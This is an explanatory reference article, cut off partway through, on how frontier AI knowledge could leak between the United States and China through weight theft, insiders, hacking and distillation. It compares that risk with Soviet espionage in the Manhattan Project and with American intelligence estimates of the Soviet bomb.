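# Espionage, secrecy and the spread of frontier AI knowledge between the United States and China

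## What there is to hide, and how it leaks

Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's frontier models, the AI models at or near the best general capability of their time. Most of these are large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text, and now also from images and computer code, to answer questions, write software and carry out longer tasks. Governments care who has the best models because the same abilities serve commerce, science, intelligence work and war. The United States, an open society, and China, a secretive one, are competing to build them, and each wants to know what the other knows. Can either keep its most advanced research hidden from the other, and if so, for how long?

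### Making a frontier model

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, divides the inputs to a modern AI system into compute, data and algorithms. Compute is the processing work that specialised chips do. The data come largely from public sources or commercial sellers. Algorithms are the methods that turn compute and data into a working model.

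Engineers first choose the architecture, the structure of the network before it has learned anything. Today this is nearly always a version of the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. The network contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. During pretraining, the chips run text through the network, which predicts each next fragment. The training program compares each prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights to reduce the error slightly, repeating this over trillions of words.

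The resulting model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so the company trains it further in a second stage called post-training. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's answers, and further training makes it more likely to give the kind they prefer. The company then loads the finished weights onto servers and sells access. Running a trained model is called inference and costs much less than training. RAND's earlier report on protecting weights (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to process about 750 words.

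### What a rival could take

That gap in cost makes the weights the obvious target, since they hold the result of all the chips, data and methods that went into the training run. According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only chips for inference and the architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. The thief can then use the model without restrictions or monitoring. RAND puts frontier models in the terabytes, and their size makes an unauthorised copy easier to notice or stop. Even so, RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

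An algorithmic insight is a technique or design know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper to build. It may concern pretraining (such as a new architecture or a better way to clean data), post-training (such as RLHF) or inference (such as a way to serve more users from the same chips). Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't count general knowledge that is already public as an algorithmic insight. Such insights add up quickly. Between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months.

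Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine someone obtaining the core of RLHF before its inventors described it in public. The thief would have had no new model to run, but every model he trained from then on would have been better. In that respect, a stolen insight can be worth more than any single set of weights. It is worth much less to someone without the chips, data and engineers to use it, although he could still sell it to someone who has them.

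*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) gives the best estimates of how much compute and methods each contribute to performance. It relates the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to their training compute, release period and developer. A tenfold increase in compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. Between the best model of the first period and the best of the last, compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, while methods that spread across the field had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute. At the frontier, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance. Methods mattered far more for less capable models. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest fixed score fell by a factor of 50.

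So a rival with the recipe but too few chips should expect to build good small models and to have a lasting deficit at the frontier. This prediction deserves some caution because it comes from a regression that gives each company one constant advantage. If a laboratory discovered a trick halfway through the period, its effect would be part of the unexplained variation, which is 32–47% of the total. The data also stop in March 2025, a year and a half ago.

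Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the Chinese company DeepSeek's models of late 2024 and early 2025 to illustrate how better algorithms can offset a shortage of hardware. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, read the same models differently in March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He argued that the cost of a given level of capability was already falling about fourfold a year, that DeepSeek was one more point on that curve, and that more chips still produce a better model at any point on it. This argument supports export controls on chips, which Amodei campaigns for. Both sides accept that insights make a given capability cheaper, but whether that lets a country with fewer chips catch up at the frontier remains in dispute.

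Tacit knowledge is skill that people pass on by working together and that nobody has fully written down, such as knowing which early signs mean a training run is going wrong or which published results are not worth trying. It is hard to measure, but Mertens and colleagues find that, after allowing for developer and release period, models at the 90th percentile turned compute into test scores 41 times more efficiently than models at the 10th. Some of that spread must come from models built for special purposes, but some presumably reflects tacit knowledge, which suggests that even a developer that owns a recipe gets uneven results from it.

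The company also sells the model's answers to customers it doesn't know. A rival can collect these answers in bulk and train another model on them, a practice called distillation. This gives the rival some of the original model's ability, but not its weights or the method used to train it.

### Six properties of an insight

Weights are all large files, but insights vary so much that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe them by six properties, four of which affect how hard an insight is to guard.

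*Size* is the simplest factor. Amodei spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", which an employee could memorize. A training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines would be much harder to memorize. *Access* means how many people need the insight to do their jobs. A model's architecture is hard to keep secret in this respect, as RAND points out, because both the researchers who improve the model and the engineers who make it run faster need to know it.

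*Medium* is where the insight is stored, which may be code, documents, slides, chat messages or people's heads. In early 2023 a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging and took details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds its AI. *Observability* is whether outsiders can infer the insight from the product. Once a reasoning model was on sale, anyone could see the idea behind it, which is to work through a problem at length before answering. A subtle training trick may leave no visible trace in the product.

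The other two properties affect the insight's value to a thief. *Transferability* is how well it carries over to other models, chips and tasks. The transformer is the extreme case, since its inventors tested it mainly on translation and developers now use it for text, images and sound. *Shelf life* is how long the insight stays valuable before something better replaces it or someone else finds it independently. In January 2020 OpenAI researchers published rules for dividing a compute budget between a larger model and more data. In March 2022 a team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, showed that developers should devote more of that budget to data. A spy who had stolen the first set of rules could have used them for a little over two years before better ones were published.

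Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how much information it contains. The central idea of the transformer, for example, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

### The routes

| Route | What happens | What it carries best |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | A laboratory releases papers, code or an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download) | Insights; weights, if the developer chooses |
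| Hiring | A researcher moves to another employer or country | Tacit knowledge |
| Observation of a product | Outsiders use the model, time it and test it | Hints about methods, and proof that something is possible |
| Insiders | A person with legitimate access takes or passes on protected information | Any of it |
| Hacking | An outsider breaks into accounts, devices or servers | Documents, code, weights |
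| Distillation | A rival trains a model on another model's answers | Ability, without the method behind it |

Spies can use several of these at once. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues catalogue 44 ways of attack, and RAND grades defences on a five-level scale according to the attackers they can withstand, from amateurs to the most capable states. The experts at their workshop in May 2025 worried most about employees, both those who are bribed or planted and honest ones who talk too freely at conferences and parties. They judged several methods feasible even for amateurs, including using exposed passwords and making approaches through former employees. These are twenty specialists' judgments about what could work, not evidence of how often anyone has done it.

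Nobody outside the companies and the intelligence services has a good count of the thefts. OpenAI told its staff about the 2023 break-in that April, but the public learned of it only about fifteen months later, from the *New York Times*. According to Fortune (2024), the hacker was apparently not a foreign agent, so a break-in is not by itself evidence of state espionage. Amodei was sure that people were trying to steal his company's secrets and said that "they may be succeeding". He was asking for government help at the time, but his uncertainty also reflects how hard such theft is to detect, since copying a file leaves the original in place.

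### Where diffusion ends and theft begins

Much of this traffic is legal. Under American law, this depends on how a person acquired the knowledge. The U.S. Code (2021) counts theft, bribery, espionage and breach of a duty of secrecy among the "improper means" of acquiring a trade secret, but excludes reverse engineering and independent derivation. It is therefore lawful to read a rival's paper, study its product or find the same method independently. The U.S. Department of Justice explains in an archived manual for prosecutors that a defendant who stole a secret gains nothing by showing that he could have reverse-engineered it.

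Hiring can transfer both trade secrets and knowledge that employees are free to take with them. Under *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, facts that an employee memorised at work may be trade secrets, but the skills and talents he developed there are not. A researcher may thus take his tacit knowledge to a new employer but not the settings of the last training run, even if he has memorised them. It is unclear how anyone would enforce this distinction.

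A breach of contract is a private wrong. A customer commits one by training a competing model on an AI model's answers after accepting terms that forbid it. A breach can also be a trade-secret offence if the broken promise was to keep something secret.

The U.S. Code's *Protection of Trade Secrets* (2011) separates theft of trade secrets from economic espionage. The second offence, in the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* (2021), requires that the person intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent. "Instrumentality" includes firms that a foreign government substantially owns or controls, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *18 U.S.C. § 1831 Element Four*. An engineer who steals files to start his own company in China has committed theft, but prosecutors must also prove a link to the state to convict him of economic espionage.

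These categories determine what a government can punish, but they have little to do with how much the leader loses, because a rival gets the same method whether it reads a published paper or bribes an engineer.

### How long a lead lasts

What the leader loses is time. The effective lead is the time between one side's achieving a capability and the other's having it, by whatever route. A simple bound, which is this reference's own and serves only as a reading aid, helps in comparing cases:

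**effective lead = the smaller of R and D + A**

R is the time the rival needs to develop the capability unaided, D is the delay before it obtains the secret, and A is the time it then takes to turn the secret into a working system. R and D both start on the day the leader has the capability.

In an invented case, an American laboratory finds a new training method, and a Chinese rival would need 18 months to get there alone (R = 18). A spy delivers the method after 4 months (D = 4), and the rival needs 6 more to build a model with it (A = 6), so the lead is 10 months. If better security delays the spy until month 9, the lead grows to 15 months. If it delays him until month 15, theft would take 21 months, so the rival gets there sooner through its own research and the lead is 18 months, the longest that secrecy can make it.

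If the spy instead steals the weights in month 4, setting up servers takes two weeks, so the lead shrinks to four and a half months, though the rival still cannot build the next model. If the original theft stays the same but the rival has fewer chips, so that R rises to 30 and A to 16, the lead is 20 months, twice the original, without any improvement in secrecy.

Theft and the rival's own research help each other, but the formula treats them as separate paths. Just by learning that a method works, the rival's researchers know where to look. This shortens R, so the real lead can be shorter than the formula gives. R is also the hardest of the three numbers to know. After a successful theft, nobody can observe how long the rival would have taken without it, which is why historians still disagree about how much time the atomic spies saved the Soviet Union.

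## Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project, 1941–1949

Between 1942 and 1945 the United States, with British help, built the first atomic bombs in a secret programme called the Manhattan Project. The Soviet Union, then an ally in the war against Germany, had spies in the programme for most of that time. It tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949, about four years after the first American test and sooner than Washington expected. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord retells this history for people working on new technologies, including AI, and uses it to estimate how quickly secrets leak. He takes many of his dates from Richard Rhodes's books, and some of them need correcting.

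### What physicists already knew

In December 1938 the chemist Otto Hahn discovered in Berlin that uranium atoms split, or fission, when neutrons strike them, and he published the result almost at once. Each split releases energy and more neutrons, which can split further atoms. If this chain reaction runs fast enough, it causes an explosion. By April 1939 a team in Paris had shown in the journal *Nature* that fission produces enough neutrons for a chain reaction, and after that any good physicist could see that a bomb might be possible.

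In 1941 the Soviet physicists Yulii Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich calculated that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of fissile material, according to the historian David Holloway, author of *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). They built on a paper that Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee in Britain, had published openly the year before. The German invasion of June 1941 stopped their work before they could publish it.

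Soviet scientists did not know how to produce the material for a bomb. A uranium bomb needs uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium, and separating it from the rest took about 60% of the Manhattan Project's budget. The alternative is plutonium, which forms from uranium during the controlled chain reaction in a nuclear reactor and can then be extracted chemically. Either route required trying many ways of doing each step to find one that worked. Soviet intelligence understood that it lacked this practical knowledge. When the theoretical physicist Boris Podolsky offered his help in 1943, it lost interest in him because it had plenty of theorists at home, according to the historian John Earl Haynes in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *John Earl Haynes's Interview* (2017).

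### From Cairncross to Koval

The first big leak came from London. In July 1941 the MAUD committee, six physicists studying the feasibility of an atomic bomb for the British government, reported that about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would make a bomb, and that Britain could have one in two or three years. John Cairncross, a Soviet spy since the 1930s, was private secretary to Lord Hankey, a minister who received the committee's papers. He passed a summary to the Soviets within about two months. Cairncross maintained until his death in 1995 that he had given Moscow nothing important, but KGB files identify him as the source, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*.

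The Soviet government did nothing with the report for a year. The German army was approaching Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the Soviet police and intelligence services, suspected that material this good was a trap. Officials finally showed it to the physicist Igor Kurchatov in the autumn of 1942, shortly before he took charge of a small Soviet uranium programme. He concluded that very good physicists had written it and that a bomb was much more feasible than his colleagues had thought.

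Klaus Fuchs gave away more than any other known spy in the Manhattan Project. He was a German communist who had fled to Britain in 1933. He joined the British atomic programme in 1941 and offered his services to the Soviet Union later that year, according to *Klaus Fuchs*, an account by MI5, the British security service. For a time he handed documents to a courier in Banbury, near Oxford. The British then sent him to New York with a group of scientists joining the Manhattan Project, where he worked on gaseous diffusion, a method of separating uranium isotopes. In August 1944 he moved to Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs. He later met Harry Gold, a Philadelphia chemist who worked as a Soviet courier, on a bridge in Santa Fe and gave him the plans of the plutonium bomb.

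Theodore Hall was a 19-year-old Harvard graduate when he arrived at Los Alamos in 1944. While on leave in New York that autumn, he sought out Soviet intelligence and offered to spy. His reports on the plutonium bomb were less detailed than Fuchs's, but they allowed Moscow to check the two physicists' reports against each other. David Greenglass, an Army machinist, made models of the explosive parts of the same bomb. His wife Ruth and his brother-in-law Julius Rosenberg, who ran a network of engineers spying for Moscow, recruited him late in 1944.

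George Koval was born in America, moved to the Soviet Union with his communist parents and took an engineering degree in Moscow. He returned to America in the late 1930s as an agent of the GRU, Soviet military intelligence. The U.S. Army drafted him, noticed his technical ability and, by luck for the GRU, assigned him to radiation safety at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the project enriched its uranium. He reported on the device that starts the chain reaction in the plutonium bomb, probably in 1945.

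Historians are still adding to the list of known spies. Russell McNutt, an engineer recruited by Rosenberg, helped design the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge. *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Project* (The Moscow Times, 2019) reports that Haynes and the historian Harvey Klehr identified another spy, Seborer, only in 2019. Haynes warns that almost nothing has come out of the GRU's archives, so there may be more spies whom nobody has named.

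Several of Ord's dates differ from those in other accounts, including the U.S. Department of Energy's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (OSTI, 1995) and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spies*.

| Event | Ord | Other accounts |
|---|---|---|
| MAUD summary reaches the Soviets | September 1941 | First word of a bomb programme in September (OSTI); report in Moscow in October (Holloway) |
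| Soviets notice that physicists have stopped publishing | 1940 | A physicist warns Stalin in April 1942 (OSTI) |
| Hall hands over a description of the plutonium bomb | October 1944 | First contact in October, first delivery in December (Smithsonian magazine) |
| Fuchs's detailed plans of the plutonium bomb | October 1945 | Spring 1945 (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History) |

The last row matters most. Its two dates may both be right, since Fuchs met Gold more than once and papers took time to travel and be translated. Moscow was certainly well informed before October. Holloway describes agents' reports from before the American test of July 1945 that correctly predicted a plutonium device but gave the date as 10 July, a few days early, and the expected yield as only 5 kilotons.

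Ord also lists "Perseus", an unknown physicist who is said to have passed on 237 summaries of secret American papers in the spring of 1943. It is disputed whether any such person existed. OSTI describes an unidentified engineer or scientist with that codename who worked on the fringes of the project, turned down a job at Los Alamos for family reasons, and was sometimes mistaken for the source who turned out to be Hall. Ord names Lona Cohen as the courier for Perseus, whereas Smithsonian magazine says she collected papers from Hall in August 1945 and smuggled them past a search in a box of tissues. Ord's physicist may be a blend of several real people, possibly including McNutt, who had a family and a summer resort to look after and refused to move to Oak Ridge.

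### How Fuchs was found

American codebreakers exposed Fuchs years after he had left Los Alamos. By the late 1940s, codebreakers in the Venona project could read some of the cables that Soviet intelligence stations in the United States had sent to Moscow during the war. One 1944 message contained scientific information from inside the Manhattan Project. Investigators narrowed the suspects to two German-born physicists, Fuchs and Peierls, and in 1949 they settled on Fuchs.

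MI5 needed a confession because neither government wanted to admit in court that it could read Soviet codes, and MI5 had found nothing incriminating in Fuchs's letters or telephone calls. William Skardon, a former policeman, spent several months gaining Fuchs's confidence. He confronted Fuchs in December 1949, after the Soviet Union had tested its bomb, and Fuchs confessed the following month. Fuchs received the maximum sentence of 14 years. His description of his courier led the FBI to Gold. The KGB had been short of couriers and had also sent Gold to Greenglass, so Gold led the FBI to Greenglass, who named Rosenberg. Hall's name was in the cables too, but he admitted nothing and the US government never charged him.

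### What the documents were worth

On 29 September 1944 Kurchatov wrote to Beria that he had spent the past month making a preliminary study of 3,000 pages of new material about uranium work abroad (letter printed in Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025, *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*). A later Soviet estimate, which Ord takes from Rhodes, puts the total material at about 10,000 typewritten pages. Kurchatov's laboratory had 100 people in 1944, including support staff.

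The most valuable information from the spies was probably the plutonium route, which Soviet physicists learned of in March 1943. The route required a reactor, which they had ruled out after calculating in 1940 that it would need enriched uranium. They had considered only even mixtures of uranium with a moderator, a material such as graphite that slows neutrons down so that they split more atoms. Then the spies reported that the Americans and British were working on reactors that ran on natural uranium, but passed on little about how to build one. Knowing that it could be done, the Soviet physicists tried uneven arrangements and almost at once found the right one, with lumps of uranium spaced in a lattice.

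The bomb's design was harder to guess. A uranium bomb can work like a gun that fires one piece of uranium into another. Plutonium from a reactor contains an impurity that splits by itself, so in a gun the chain reaction would start too early and the bomb would fizzle. Los Alamos solved this with implosion, in which explosives around a ball of plutonium squeeze it inward very fast and evenly. The bomb needs explosive lenses, which are charges shaped to focus the blast, and an initiator, which supplies neutrons at the right moment. Soviet physicists had no plutonium to test, so they first learned of the impurity problem from Fuchs. Greenglass supplied information on the lenses and the initiator, and Fuchs described the whole bomb in great detail. Ord thinks the Americans would probably not have finished in time without three particular experts on implosion.

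Much of the rest saved the Soviets from wasted effort. The Americans had tried several ways of separating uranium and of making plutonium, and the Soviets could read which had worked and at what cost. Kurchatov told the official Mikhail Pervukhin that espionage had supplied "very important guidelines for our research", in a letter quoted in the Carnegie Corporation of New York's (1995) summary of Holloway's book. But one method that the Americans, British and Soviets all abandoned, separating uranium with centrifuges, later succeeded. After the war, small teams made centrifuges work about fifty times as efficiently as the other methods.

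Soviet scientists still had to work out how to use the stolen papers. Kovalchuk and colleagues argue that the intelligence would have been useless without these scientists' calculations and proof. They work at the institute that Kurchatov founded and may favor its scientists, but Holloway agrees that the Soviet Union had people who could use the intelligence and that it could have built a bomb without it, only more slowly. Kurchatov kept his source secret from most of the scientists, and they credited him with remarkable scientific intuition. Kurchatov and Khariton chose to copy the American plutonium bomb for the first test because, as Khariton told Holloway, they were under pressure to be quick.

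Stolen designs contributed less to the Soviet hydrogen bomb than to the atomic bomb. In 1948 Fuchs gave the Soviets an American concept for a hydrogen bomb. The Soviet leadership set up two groups to study the problem but shared his material with only one of them. Andrei Sakharov, who worked in the other group, came up with the design that the Soviet Union tested in 1953.

### How much time the spies saved

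Most estimates of the time espionage saved the Soviet bomb program fall between one and two years. OSTI estimates at least 12 to 18 months, citing *Stalin and the Bomb* among its sources. The Carnegie summary of that book gives "months or even years". Kovalchuk and colleagues estimate about a year. Rhodes estimates two years, mainly because, according to Ord, the spies told Moscow about plutonium in March 1943. Otherwise, Moscow would have had to wait until the Americans published the information in August 1945.

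That reasoning probably gives too high a figure. A 29-month head start saves the full 29 months only if the recipient has the means to use it, and Kurchatov began work in 1943 with 20 kilograms of uranium and two lathes. In May 1945 he and Beria were still asking for only 400 more people. The implosion design may also have saved less time than its difficulty suggests, because the Soviets had no plutonium for a bomb until years after they received the plans. Both points favour the lower half of the range, though Russian institutions still control some of the evidence. Russia's foreign intelligence service handed over further papers for the nuclear industry's 80th anniversary, including a 14-page memorandum by Kurchatov on enrichment, according to TASS's *Russian intelligence declassifies batch of documents related to Soviet atomic project* (2025).

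Haynes makes the bolder claim that espionage let the Soviets build the bomb for a fraction of the American cost, time and manpower. The claim about manpower is hard to reconcile with official Soviet figures, which put more than 600,000 people in the programme in 1951, whereas the Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 at its peak. The comparison is imperfect, since half or more of the Soviet total were mining or prospecting for uranium, and 1951 was two years after the first test. Still, it suggests that stolen documents did little to reduce the amount of mining and construction the Soviets had to do.

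### Why it still took four years

In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where its uranium would come from. It had not prospected seriously at home, and General Leslie Groves, the Army officer in charge of the Manhattan Project, was trying to keep the world's supply in Western hands. American troops removed 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany that was about to come under Soviet control. A Soviet team found another 100 tons hidden in a German town, and Kurchatov thought this saved him a year in building his first reactor. Ord calls it a plutonium reactor, but according to Holloway it was a small experimental one. If the find also brought the bomb forward by a full year, it saved as much time as all the spies combined did by the lowest estimates.

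In 1946 the Soviets discovered large uranium deposits in their zone of Germany. They also mined uranium in Central Asia, using prison labour, according to a review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books. Their experimental reactor started up in December 1946. The first plutonium production reactor then ran into trouble, and they had to shut it for a year. Their uranium enrichment worked so badly that they had no highly enriched uranium until 1951, which is why their first bomb was the difficult plutonium kind. Kurchatov had promised a bomb for 1947, so the 1949 test was two years behind schedule.

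In the effective-lead formula, counting from the American test in July 1945, the lead was 49 months. The plutonium secret reached Moscow 28 months before the test, so D was minus 28 months and A, the time the Soviets needed to turn the secret into a bomb, was 77 months. For the bomb design, D was between about minus 2 and 3 months, depending on which date for Fuchs is right, and A was between 46 and 51 months. If the spies saved the Soviets one to two years, R, the time the Soviets would have needed on their own, was 61 to 73 months. Perfect protection against spies would therefore have given the United States a lead of five to six years instead of four.

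Partial protection would have gained even less time than the formula implies. With A fixed, the formula adds a year to the lead if the design leaks a year later. But the Soviets were finding uranium and building reactors while they studied the design, and they couldn't use it until they had plutonium. They could have received the plans in late 1946 and perhaps still tested in 1949.

Ord's table of dates, of which these are the rows for bombs, points the same way.

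| | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | France | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 1952 | 1960 | 1964 |
| Fusion (hydrogen) bomb | 1952 | 1953 | 1957 | 1968 | 1967 |

Ord notes that the Soviet device of 1953 got most of its power from fission and that the first true Soviet fusion bomb came in 1955. Britain tested its first atomic bomb in 1952, three years after the Soviet Union, even though British scientists had worked at Los Alamos with permission and took home what they knew. Lack of knowledge therefore can't have been the main thing holding either country back. Stalin's government put the bomb ahead of everything else in a ruined country, and that probably mattered more than whether the knowledge came from spies or colleagues.

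### Secrecy that gave itself away

Several important facts leaked because of attempts to hide them, or because the Americans could not both use the bomb and conceal it.

From 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in the United States, urged his colleagues to stop publishing on fission, and by the end of 1940 articles on the subject were disappearing from the journals. Georgii Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed this, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to warn him that the silence might mean secret work on an atomic bomb. Ord doubts that the Americans had any realistic way to avoid sending this signal. The Soviets had got surprisingly little from the papers that did appear. In 1940 an American team published its discovery of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium, over the protests of other scientists. Soviet physicists found the article only three years later, after they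 had learned through espionage that plutonium mattered.

Groves expected the project's scientists to scatter and talk after the war, so he commissioned an official account to set limits on what they could disclose. The Smyth Report, published on 12 August 1945, covered reactors, plutonium and the separation of uranium but left out implosion and certain other details. Anyone who revealed the omitted material could then face prosecution. Soviet scientists already knew much of what was in the report and used it mainly to check their spies' information. But the first printing contained a sentence on reactor poisoning, in which by-products of fission absorb neutrons and can stop the chain reaction. The editors removed the sentence from the next version. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and so learned that the Americans wanted to hide this problem.

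The bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 revealed the most important fact about the atomic bomb, which was that it worked. No government could be sure of this beforehand, and none wanted to spend a noticeable share of its wartime economy on a failure. Stalin had known of the American programme for years, but four years of stolen documents had not persuaded him to expand his own beyond the scale of a laboratory. Two weeks after Hiroshima he made the bomb the highest priority of the Soviet state, and in January 1946 he told Kurchatov to spare no expense.

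### Why compartments did not stop the insiders

Groves relied on compartmentalization, which limited each person to the part of the project that their work required. This restricted what a machinist like Greenglass could learn, but it did little to restrict a theorist like Fuchs, who couldn't calculate how a bomb would implode without knowing what was in it. Moscow could also combine information from different compartments. At Los Alamos it had a senior physicist, a junior physicist and a machinist, all working on the plutonium bomb. Because none of them knew about the others, catching one did not automatically expose the rest.

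Compartmentalization also divided the agencies protecting the project. The Army did not tell the FBI what the Manhattan Project was, and the FBI took a couple of years to work it out. In 1944 surveillance teams from both agencies followed the chemist Martin Kamen to lunch with a Soviet officer in San Francisco and ran into each other in the restaurant doorway. The project dismissed Kamen, who later said that he had talked only about nuclear medicine.

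Security officers stopped some leaks. The FBI saw Clarence Hiskey, a chemist on the project in Chicago, with a known GRU officer, and the Army called him up as a reserve officer and posted him to rural Canada. Joseph Weinberg, a physicist at Berkeley, offered his help to a Communist Party organizer whose house the FBI had bugged. In both cases, the FBI or the Army was already watching the person he met. Fuchs passed his material through a chemist, Hall through his college roommate and Greenglass through his wife, and nobody followed these couriers to New Mexico.

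Background checks on the insiders also failed. MI5 reviewed Fuchs's record after the war, including old reports that he had been a communist, and found nothing it thought incriminating. Harvard professors had recommended Hall. Koval left his Moscow degree off his Army forms. A rule against foreigners would not have kept these spies out either, since Hall, Greenglass, Koval and McNutt were Americans and Fuchs became a British citizen in 1942.

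Most of the known atomic spies acted from conviction, which made them hard to spot because they showed no sudden wealth and some of the best had volunteered. Fuchs believed that the Soviet Union, as an ally, had a right to know about the bomb. Hall said decades later that he had feared an American monopoly. OSTI concludes that the government could hardly have kept spies out of the project, given so many sympathisers and such a large Soviet network already in place.

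### Do secrets always leak this fast?

Ord estimates that the project's key ideas leaked roughly two months to two years after each breakthrough. He doesn't show the calculation, but two months matches the MAUD report, which was finished in July 1941 and reached the Soviets by September. Two years matches plutonium, which American chemists isolated early in 1941 and the Soviets heard about in March 1943. The delay was nearly three years if counted from May 1940, when American physicists first worked out that plutonium should make a bomb.

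He then applies the range to AI. He argues that if keeping secrets was this hard in wartime, it may be harder in peacetime or in a company. A group with security as good as that of Los Alamos would still have rivals just behind it and almost no spare time to make its system safe, so it should do safety research alongside its other work rather than at the end.

Ord himself raises the objection that only the Soviet Union managed this, and in circumstances that may not recur. It had invested heavily in spying. Thousands of educated Americans and Britons, including some physicists, belonged to communist parties. The Soviet Union was also an ally, and the United States was sending it vast amounts of goods and industrial information under the Lend-Lease programme. The Soviets called their atomic haul "Super Lend-Lease" and flew it out from the same airfield as the Lend-Lease shipments. Ord grants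 that the objection has some merit, but still guesses that spying will remain highly effective and hard to defend against. He suggests that a belief in open technology could motivate leakers as communism once did.

Germany's failure is good evidence for the objection, though it has another possible explanation. Germany tried to build a large spy network in the United States, but as far as anyone knows none of its agents got into the Manhattan Project. It had few sympathisers among the scientists, many of whom had fled from Hitler. But American counterintelligence was also looking hardest for Germans, and Haynes ranks the Soviets fourth among its targets, after Germany, Japan and Italy. The comparison therefore can't show how much of Germany's failure came from having fewer sympathisers and how much from facing a better defence.

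Ord's range is better supported than the conclusion he draws from it. He measures how soon an idea reached Moscow, but the MAUD report was there for a year before a physicist saw it. The Soviets knew about plutonium more than two years before the American test, yet they didn't test their own bomb until four years after it. How far a rival lags depends on how much it still has to build after learning the secret, and the Soviet Union had to build an entire industry.

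## What Washington knew of the Soviet and Chinese bombs

American intelligence had no spy like Fuchs in Moscow or Beijing, so it had to judge Soviet and Chinese progress mostly from outside. It had already misjudged Germany's. Fear of a German bomb drove the Manhattan Project, although the German army had decided in 1942 not to attempt one on an industrial scale. The Americans learned how little Germany had done only after their armies advanced into Europe. In November 1944 the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists searching for German atomic work, found papers in Strasbourg that pointed to a small research programme. In the spring of 1945 it captured the physicist Werner Heisenberg and his colleagues.

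The CIA scientist Henry Lowenhaupt writes in *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* that these Germans had not yet achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, and that none of their methods of separating uranium was near production. The CIA historian Donald Steury (2005) writes in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that Heisenberg was on the verge of building a bomb, which is hard to reconcile with Lowenhaupt's account. Secrecy had made the weak German programme look dangerous, but it made the Soviet programme look weaker than it was.

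### The bomb that was due in 1953

In October 1946, the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates made its first forecast of the Soviet bomb, which was a single paragraph long. Its later forecasts were more precise but less accurate.

| Date of forecast | When the Soviets would have a bomb |
|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | Some time between 1950 and 1953 |
| 15 December 1947 | Almost certainly not before 1951; doubtful before 1953 |
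| July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | The same |
| 20 September 1949 | Most probably mid-1953 |

The last of these forecasts came three weeks after the Soviet test of 29 August 1949. It appears in a collection of declassified documents by Burr (2009), a historian at the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington.

Many of the analysts were physicists and engineers from the Manhattan Project's intelligence section. They had hoped to follow Soviet work through published papers, with some help from secret sources, but by March 1948 the CIA's field officers reported that no useful science was coming out of the Soviet Union. The analysts therefore reasoned from what a bomb programme needs, above all uranium. The United States had a near-monopoly of the richest ore, which was at least half uranium, whereas Soviet ore often contained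 only 1–2%. An Anglo-American trust was buying up foreign supplies, and export controls covered the equipment for processing uranium. Prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviets had little uranium of their own.

In June 1947 the analysts concluded that the Soviets had at best a small pilot reactor, a stage the Americans had reached in December 1942. The Americans had needed another 31 months to reach their first test. Adding the same interval to June 1947 gives January 1950, which the report called the "absolute lower limit" for a Soviet bomb.

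American experience was a good guide to the Soviet timetable, though Steury thinks it was a poor one. The first Soviet reactor started up in December 1946, and adding the 31 months the Americans had taken from first reactor to first test gives July 1949, a month before the Soviet test. The match was partly luck, because the stolen design saved the Soviets time while trouble with their first production reactor delayed them by a year. But the analysts' worst-case date was wrong mainly because they did not know when the first reactor had started, and their most probable date was wrong because they trusted the uranium figures.

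They had evidence against those figures. In December 1946 an engineer at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was making very pure calcium, which can be used to extract uranium metal from its ore. By January output was 30 tons a month, enough to produce 60 tons of uranium metal. The whole United States made 3–5 tons of the calcium a year. Later in 1947 the CIA obtained shipping papers for three rail cars of calcium bound for Elektrostal, a town near Moscow where German specialists were making uranium metal.

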